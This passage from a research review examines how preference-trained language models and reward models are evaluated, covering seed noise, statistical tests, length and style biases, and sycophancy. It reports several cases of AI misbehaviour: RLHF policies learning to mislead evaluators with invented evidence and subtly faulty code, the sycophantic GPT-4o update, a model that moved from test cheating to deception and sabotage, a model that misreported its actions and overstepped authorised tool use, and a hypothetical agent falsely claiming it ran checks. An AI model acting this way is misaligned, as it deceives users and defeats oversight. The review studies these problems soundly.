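A controlled comparison in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers trained two judges from Qwen3-14B on the same data. One was rewarded for every correct verdict, and the other only when its reasoning was also right. The two were equally accurate on PPE's human votes (65.7%) and close on HelpSteer3 (75.5% and 76.3%), but their fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 were 40.1 and 54.0. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 on eight outside tests, against 59.4 for the first. The second judge was also 4 points more accurate on RewardBench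 2, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The method also can't help with an ordinary reward model, which gives a score without reasons.

### Correlations from a handful of reward models

A correlation over a small group can depend almost entirely on which reward models are in it. Malik and colleagues' published scores for the 17 reward models give these correlations with RewardBench 2:

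| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 16, without the least accurate one | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 14, without the three trained on reversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| 9, with matching lineage and prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

A paper could use the first row to claim that the benchmark predicts PPO results well, or the third to claim that higher benchmark scores predict worse PPO results. The large positive correlation in the first row comes mainly from one reward model that almost always preferred wrong answers, and the large negative one in the third comes from the mismatched reward models, which had high benchmark scores but produced poor policies. For best-of-16, the correlation is clearly positive in every row.

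A correlation measured on a small group is very uncertain, even if the group is well chosen. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.77 over nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Over seven judges, the interval is 0.68 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.95 and −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.37. The correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models is much more precise, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.91, although many of those models are variants of a few recipes and so aren't fully independent.

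Trying many measures also makes it easier to find a strong correlation by chance. Frick and colleagues examined seven metrics in seven categories on the human votes alone, and the highest of those 49 correlations will usually look strong even if some of its strength is luck.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested only six reward models. The benchmark's rank correlation with downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO from two older sets of personal preferences. A random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these results are weak support for the paper's claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor. The paper's confidence intervals show that it measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having only six models. The conditions were also favorable.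 The researchers tested a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters on the benchmark's own questions, and the judge used the same personal criteria that defined the benchmark's right answers.

### Accuracy as a minimum

Malik and colleagues respond to results like these by arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and their own experiment supports both claims. Their three reward models trained on reversed labels scored 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them scored 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4, respectively. The first policy was much worse than the untrained policy, and the second was no better than it. Above a benchmark score of about 50, lineage and prompts mattered more than further accuracy.

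On this view, a paper that compares two alignment methods by reward can cite a good benchmark score to show that its reward model meets a minimum standard, but a lead of a few points over another reward model doesn't show that its policy is better. The threshold of about 50 applies only to this setup, and a stronger policy may need a more accurate reward model to keep improving.

### An experiment that would settle the question

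A decisive experiment would need far more reward models, with accuracy, lineage, training data and size varied separately. Researchers would train several different policies with each one, using both DPO and PPO, and repeat every run with new random seeds. They would decide in advance on the benchmark metric and the rule for choosing checkpoints. People would then judge the policies blind on prompts from a different source than the benchmark's, and researchers would also run tests that a program can check.

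With 40 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.70. Training three policies three times with each reward model would take 360 PPO runs, which is why nobody has done it. The results should also include how often the higher-scoring of two decent reward models produced the better policy, since that is the choice a team faces.

A matched-pair design would need only a small fraction of the resources. Researchers could build two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores that differ in one respect, such as lineage or the quality of their reasoning, and train several policies with each. Malik and colleagues' Tulu and Llama reward models are close to such a pair, as are Lai and colleagues' two judges. Repeating those comparisons with new seeds and other policies would show whether the differences hold up.

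## Is the reported difference larger than the noise?

A reward gap between two methods is good evidence that one is better only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between training runs of the same method, for example runs with different random seeds. The evaluation signal-to-noise ratio, which is separate from the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, is one way to compare them.

### Five sources of variation

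Suppose researchers train one policy with method A and one with method B, score both on the same prompts and report A's lead. Five things could have come out differently:

| Source | What could have been different | Does an error bar over prompts include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The test could have used other prompts | Yes |
| Sampled responses | The policy could have written another answer to the same prompt | Yes |
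| Training seed | The training data could have come in another order | No |
| Checkpoint | The team could have saved the policy slightly earlier or later | No |
| Judge | The team could have used another judge or worded its instructions differently | No, apart from random changes in one judge's verdicts |

The usual error bar comes from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured average and its true value. Researchers calculate the standard error from how much A's lead varies between prompts. If a lucky seed adds 0.1 to A's score on every prompt, the average lead rises by 0.1, but the error bar doesn't change because the variation between prompts stays the same.

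Noise from the training seed can make two runs of the same recipe look like different recipes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, the standard test found significant differences more often than expected by chance. On another benchmark, it found them less often than expected.

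Wang also warns against the opposite mistake of repeating a test on the same questions and reporting only the spread of the results, which leaves out the variation due to the choice of questions. Even that spread can be large on a short test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. One of the tests has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points.

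Repeating the test with the same judge misses most of the error that the judge contributes. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the sampling temperature moved one judge's results by at most 0.6 points, while changing the format of the instructions made a difference of more than 5 points in one setting. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that also covered factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Adding test prompts widens this gap, because it reduces the ordinary standard error but not the error from the judge.

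### A lead of 0.15

Suppose method A's policy averages 0.15 more reward than method B's on 500 prompts, and the per-prompt difference has a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error of the average difference is 2.0/√500, or 0.089, so A's lead is 1.7 standard errors. Researchers conventionally require at least 1.96. If the methods were equally good, a difference of at least 1.7 standard errors in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for 1.96.

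This calculation is paired, meaning it subtracts B's score from A's on each prompt before measuring the variation. The subtraction cancels whatever the two scores on a prompt have in common. This is especially important with reward models, because their zero point can differ between prompts. If each policy's scores had a standard deviation of 4 across prompts, an unpaired calculation would give a standard error of 0.25 and a lead of only 0.6 standard errors.

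Suppose that the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs, and that the 0.15 lead comes from three runs of each method. Variation between runs then adds a standard error of 0.1 × √(2/3), or 0.082, to the difference. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total of 0.121. The lead falls to 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time.

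The table shows what more prompts or more runs would do if the lead stayed at 0.15:

| Prompts | Runs per method | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.121 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0.086 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 6 | 0.106 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.073 | 2.1 |

With three runs per method, even an unlimited number of prompts would leave the lead at 1.8 standard errors.

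Votes are noisier still, because each one records only which answer won. Each pair of models in Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment received roughly 190 votes. With that many votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so a method would need to win about 57% of them to pass the usual threshold. A reward lead of 0.15 on every prompt predicts a win rate of only 53.7%, which would take almost 700 votes to distinguish from 50%.

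### Signal and noise in benchmarks

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies the evaluation signal-to-noise ratio at an earlier stage of model development, pretraining. A team choosing between two pretraining datasets can train a small model on each and see which does better before training a large one. The paper examines which benchmarks make this choice reliable, using 30 benchmarks and, by the abstract's count, 375 models (the introduction gives 465).

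They define the two quantities for each benchmark as:

signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / average score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints / average of those scores

The team measured signal across models trained with similar amounts of compute, and noise across checkpoints because these require no extra training. To test whether checkpoints are a fair substitute for seeds, the team trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more between these runs (R-squared of 0.82 and 0.86).

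In their main test, Heineman and colleagues compared 25 pretraining datasets. For each pair, they checked whether small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) ranked the two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs ranked in the same order. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well, since a wide spread of scores is little help if each score is unstable.

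The paper tests three ways to improve a benchmark:

- **Dropping noisy subtasks.** Keeping 16 subtasks of MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 57, raised its decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The ratio may also help to find faulty questions. Of 20 subtasks with many labelling errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, although chance alone would put about seven there.
- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the average score of each model's last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the combined score for all 30 benchmarks.
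- **Replacing right-or-wrong scores.** The team measured how improbable the correct answer was under the model, in bits per byte of text. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, this raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46.0% to 76.7%.

The idea of comparing differences with noise carries over to alignment methods, but the ratio itself doesn't. Suppose 25 models score between 40% and 60% on a benchmark, with an average of 50%, and one model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 0.4 and the noise is 0.01, which gives an excellent ratio of 40. But two alignment methods that start from the same model might differ by only 0.5 points, no more than the variation between checkpoints. A high ratio shows that a benchmark can separate very different models, such as Heineman and colleagues' models, which were trained on different datasets.

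The three improvements also have limits. Averaging checkpoints assumes that the score has levelled off, but under overoptimization the later checkpoints may be getting steadily worse. Bits per byte can only be measured against a correct answer, which a request for advice doesn't have. It can also give a poor score to a preference-trained model that writes good answers but assigns a low probability to the preferred response in a dataset. A team that picks the subtasks where its own two methods score furthest apart will tend to keep those where chance made the gap largest, so it should use other models to choose the subtasks.

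### Picking the best run

Selection alone could produce the lead of 0.15. Suppose a team tries ten settings for its new method, all as good as the baseline, and reports the best of the ten runs, but trains the baseline once. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, the new method would appear about 0.15 better on average. Reporting the best of ten checkpoints from one run has a smaller effect, because those checkpoints resemble each other.

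Choosing the winner on separate validation prompts doesn't correct for a lucky seed, because the lucky run really did produce a better policy and will probably still look better on new prompts. To find out whether the method is better, the team has to train the chosen setting again with new seeds.

In practice, some settings are better than others, so a longer search also finds real improvements that a less-tuned baseline lacks. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of settings and concluded that DPO needs tuning for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. Tuning can improve results by more than the gains that papers report. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added a tunable β to ORPO and ASFT. Tuning it raised length-controlled win rates on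 AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. If only one method in a comparison had been tuned this way, the result would have looked like a substantial advance.

Unequal tuning isn't always obvious from a paper's description. *InCo-DPO* (2025) took its baseline's settings from an earlier paper's recommendations "to ensure a fair comparison", and searched over four learning rates for its own method. The recommended settings may well have been good, but only the new method was tuned on the task being tested.

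Giving every algorithm the same tuning budget removes the advantage of extra tuning. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Each algorithm had three settings with three possible values each, which made 27 combinations. But the Google-led team shortlisted the best runs partly by reward, and it warns that some high rewards came from policies that repeated identical outputs.

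The same team measured win rates on 200 prompts, with a judge that was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, a policy that gives the better response in 60% of comparisons will win only 54% of them. That 4-point lead over an even split is barely larger than the standard error of 3.5 points. The tests can separate strong algorithms from weak ones, but they can't reliably rank the strong ones.

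### Re-running claimed gains

Few studies retest other papers' preference-training gains under equal conditions, and fewer use several seeds. The largest multi-seed test of DPO's variants, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. It measured accuracy on GSM8K rather than reward.

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there would be about a 62% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.26%. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse:

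| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Li recommends that practitioners use DPO, but the experiment doesn't show that the variants are equal to it. According to the paper, five runs were enough to detect a 1-point gain 80% of the time. But if a variant's results spread as widely as DPO's, the detectable gain by a standard calculation is nearly 5 points without the correction and nearly 8 with it, so ORPO's 4.1-point lead could easily be real.

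Another reason for caution is that Li used default settings and gave SimPO the same β as DPO. SimPO divides log-probabilities by response length, so the same β has a different effect. The training software also had a bug that fed the data in the same order whatever the seed. Before Li fixed it, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. In the table's experiment, each of 12 of the 20 methods had the same final loss in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the spread in their accuracy. The published standard deviations may therefore not accurately measure variation between seeds.

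The ranking also changed with model size. SimPO came last among the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Part of its advantage came from putting answers in the format the test required. The main methods were 19 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems. That gap is smaller than the standard error of a single MATH score, which is about 0.6 points.

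Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates, and many of the advantages that earlier papers had reported disappeared. With a 3-billion-parameter model, most confidence intervals overlapped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, one difference remained after equal tuning. The four pairwise methods, which compare the two responses in a pair and include DPO and ORPO, all beat the four pointwise methods, which score each response separately. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the labels meant nothing, the chance of the pairwise methods taking the top four places would be 1 in 70 (p = 0.014). The same split appeared with a Mistral model.

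*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also used several seeds and found that random selection is hard to beat when choosing which preference pairs to collect for online DPO.

Some gains clearly exceed the variation between seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained its own method and SimPO with three new seeds, and reported the seed used during development separately. On the new seeds, its method led SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, an average of 3.1 (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.7). In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe its own internal states, DPO raised the main score by 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. But that gain is measured against the model before DPO, which is usually easier to beat than a rival method.

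Seed variation in preference training depends on the setup, so one can't assume a typical value. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences on three models with three seeds. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found training variation roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, though in ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference training. This was noticed only after several recipes had been compared as if the noise were zero.

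### Better tests and what they cost

Paired tests use scores that the team already has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the paired difference and its standard error, and sampling several responses per prompt to reduce noise. Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points to pass an unpaired test, but only by 2–4 points to pass a paired test that averages many responses.

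If a team samples ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and responses to the same prompt get nearly equal scores, the 5,000 scores contain little more information than 500 would. Treating the scores as independent makes the standard error about three times too small. A clustered standard error corrects this by grouping the responses to each prompt. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and clustered standard errors from evaluation results.

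The extra training runs are the main expense. In the last row of the example's table, testing a single lead of 0.15 takes 12 runs. That is affordable for small models, since Li estimates that about 240 runs cost $705 in total, but it may be too expensive for a large policy trained with PPO. Measuring the variation on a smaller model is only a rough substitute. Li's DPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but two runs at 3 billion scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

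Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.6. A simple test that allows for this compares the three average scores of one method with the three of the other and requires a lead of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.

A team that can run each method only once can still learn which of the two resulting policies to release. An error bar over prompts is suitable for that decision because it concerns only those two policies, but it is a mistake to use the same error bar for a claim about the methods.

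### Reliable and meaningful differences

With 100,000 prompts, a reward lead of 0.02 between two finished policies would be more than three standard errors, so it would almost certainly be real. It would also be very hard to notice, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better policy a win rate of only 50.5% if the lead is the same on every prompt.

A lead that isn't statistically significant may still be large enough to matter. In the example with three runs of each method, method A leads by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.39. If the lead were the same on every prompt, that interval would correspond to win rates for A from 48% to 60%. A could be slightly worse than B or usefully better, so "no significant difference" wouldn't mean that the methods are equal.

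Researchers can decide before training how large a lead would justify switching methods. If they choose 0.3, an interval from −0.09 to 0.39 includes values on both sides of that threshold, so they need more runs. An interval from 0.01 to 0.05 shows that the new method is better, but not by enough to adopt.

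## Does winning approval mean better behaviour in use?

Human voters can sincerely prefer a new method's answers, by a margin far larger than the noise, even though the method produces a model that behaves worse in use. Votes, ratings and reward scores measure approval, meaning how much a person or a judge likes an answer on reading it. An aligned model also has to be honest, safe and useful when someone later acts on its advice or runs its code. Approval is good evidence of that when the reader can tell a good answer from a bad one, but weaker evidence when the answer's appearance sways the reader or when checking it would take more time or knowledge than the reader has.

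### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a reward gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and compared the average rewards within each bin. If training had only made the answers longer, each bin's average would have stayed the same.

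| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length before and after PPO | Gain in reward | Share of the gain left within bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to general questions | 100 and 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 203 and 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | A language model told to write better and worse replies | 59 and 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27% |

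On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain came from anything other than longer answers. That figure is rough because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers close to a target length. Policies trained on length alone had win rates of 56%, 59% and 64% against the starting model on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. Language models judged the answers in place of people.

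Another of the paper's results shows that these judges do more than count words. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model for WebGPT, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length won 56% with answers of 118 tokens. Training must have changed something besides length, and the team suspects that the drift penalty pushed the policy towards more descriptive writing instead of padding. The longer answers may have been useful, but a win rate of 58% doesn't prove that a policy learned what the labelers cared about, since a policy trained with a reward that used none of their choices did almost as well.

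### What judges penalise

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had language-model judges score models' answers on the original version of Arena-Hard, both overall and on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. Each judge gave both the overall score and the criterion scores, so its style score may partly repeat its general impression.

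Their second experiment avoids that problem. They edited the answers of the top-scoring model and measured how far its score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact reversed | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

For someone relying on the answers, a reversed fact is much worse than sarcasm.

Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two sets of tests that have right answers. The human votes correlated with those sets at 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but the pattern suggests that a judge's scores can match people's votes fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether answers are correct.

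### Reward model biases in 2025 and 2026

A reward model that favours long or tidy answers isn't necessarily wrong, because people may like them too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares reward models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of answers. For each of five features, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to have more of that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

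Four reward models disagreed with the human majority most often about vague answers and answers full of jargon, more than half the time in each case. They disagreed least about lists, at around 15%, because both the models and people strongly preferred answers with lists. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A policy could therefore raise its win rate with such a judge through flattery that people don't prefer.

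The training data may be part of the cause. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, the labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Some of those answers were probably better for other reasons, but a reward model can't easily separate those reasons from the list. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced the average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

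Newer reward models have different biases from older ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a wordy correct one. An older model favored the wordy answer. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and more often scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

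All five reward models also penalized expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt. Optimizing a policy for such a score rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right, so becoming less honest in this way would raise its reward.

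Fein and colleagues then added a user's suggestion to each question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so there was no good reason for it to defer to the user.

| Reward model | Sides with the user when the user is right | Sides with the user when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen) | 84.0% | 43.1% |
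| Skywork, 8 billion parameters (Qwen) | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 99.6% | 58.3% |

An average score can hide this fault. Suppose users suggest answers to 100 such questions and are right 95 times. By the rates in the table, the Allen Institute's model makes about 3 mistakes and the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork model makes about 5. If the users are right only 80 times, the Allen Institute's model makes about 12 mistakes and the Skywork model about 8. A test in which users are usually right would therefore favor the more sycophantic reward model, although it does far more harm to people who are mistaken.

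Researchers now have tests for such faults. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three. One covers seven superficial qualities, including an assertive tone and appeals to authority, and another uses arena votes in which people preferred the less polished answer.

### Penalising one bias and feeding another

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each known bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) did this for length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

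The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage. The paper's explanation is that sounding sure also earns reward, so a policy that can no longer gain reward through length gains it through confidence instead. The penalty was severe, since a gap of 4 points corresponds to a 98% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. A milder one might do less harm.

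Someone who checked only length would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always show whether a bias has gone or only moved. If the test set contains no short, overconfident answers, two corrected reward models can give identical scores to everything in it, even though one of them gives such answers an enormous reward. Knowing the true quality of every response in the set doesn't help, because the responses that cause the problem appear only after training.

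The team reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward and reporting how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change. This is a reasonable minimum, although it can't detect a bias that nobody thought to measure.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

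People can often see through padding and flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the more serious possibility that preference training makes wrong answers harder to recognise. The test required tasks with known right answers that evaluators would find hard to check.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

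In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write tests for it. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The rule agreed with an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did.

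The evaluators didn't know whether each answer came from the model before or after PPO, and none of them saw the same question twice.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
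| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two options, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's checks.

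The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Most evaluators got worse, including nine out of ten of the programmers, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so it wasn't due to less effort. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less, which showed that the fault lay in the reward rather than in PPO.

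These were small models by current standards, and three minutes isn't long enough to read the whole passage. With more time, many evaluators might not have been misled. But ordinary users and arena voters are often in a hurry too, and much preference data comes from people in similar conditions. Bringing in new human judges, the usual remedy for a suspect reward model, is therefore not enough when they can't check the answers properly.

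### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval favouring worse behaviour in deployment is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

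OpenAI's tests before release included automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with experts and a small user trial. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the users' approval and released the model.

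The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided from usage and user reports that something was wrong, and had changed the instructions ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on sessions.

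This is the company's own early assessment, without published scores, and it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It's still strong evidence that the problem wasn't a poor imitation of human judgement, because the approval came from real users of the product. A short trial recorded whether people liked the replies, but the harm came from what the replies encouraged them to believe or do.

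### Behaviour that answers don't reveal

A judge who compares two final messages can't see everything a model did. Suppose a model working as an agent skips half the checks it was asked to run and reports that it ran them all. Its report will look more complete than an honest one, and most judges would prefer it. To discover the lie, a judge would have to compare the report with the record of the agent's actions.

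A study Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that such habits can spread. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated situations. Its rewards came from automatic tests rather than human preferences, so the study isn't direct evidence about reward models. But later preference training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, while some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent, so good results in chat would have been misleading. The researchers had given the model descriptions of the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the result shows that this can happen, not how often it does.

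Tests of behaviour have since stopped at least one major release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on deception and on staying within what users had authorised. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

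In 2025, OpenAI had released a model despite its experts' doubts, but this time it gave more weight to tests of behaviour than to a gain in ability. The press reports include no scores and don't mention whether users or judges preferred GPT-6.1 Astra's answers, so this case doesn't directly compare behaviour with approval. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that asked permission at every step would pass a test of obedience but be nearly useless, so a release test needs to measure both obedience and usefulness.

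### Majorities and minorities

A single approval figure also combines the preferences of people who want different things. Suppose that 60% of users prefer blunt feedback on their writing, 40% prefer gentle feedback, and everyone always chooses the kind they prefer. A reward model fitted to their choices scores blunt feedback 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to its 60% win rate. If the reference model gives each kind half the time and β is 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward minus β times drift gives blunt feedback 98% of the time.

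| | Win rate against the reference model, counting ties as half |
|---|---|
| The 60% who like blunt feedback | 74% |
| The 40% who like gentle feedback | 26% |
| Everyone | 55% |

A paper would report the 55% as an improvement, even though two-fifths of the users have lost nearly all of the feedback they wanted. The average doesn't show this loss. More labels from the same people wouldn't help, because the reward model has already learned the average correctly.

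After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose is a partial answer, but models aren't yet good at working out what each person wants. In *Personalized RewardBench*, human annotators gave even the rejected answers at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's own criteria. Reward models fine-tuned for personal preferences did no better overall than general ones, though the data had only one question per user, which put the personalised models at a disadvantage.

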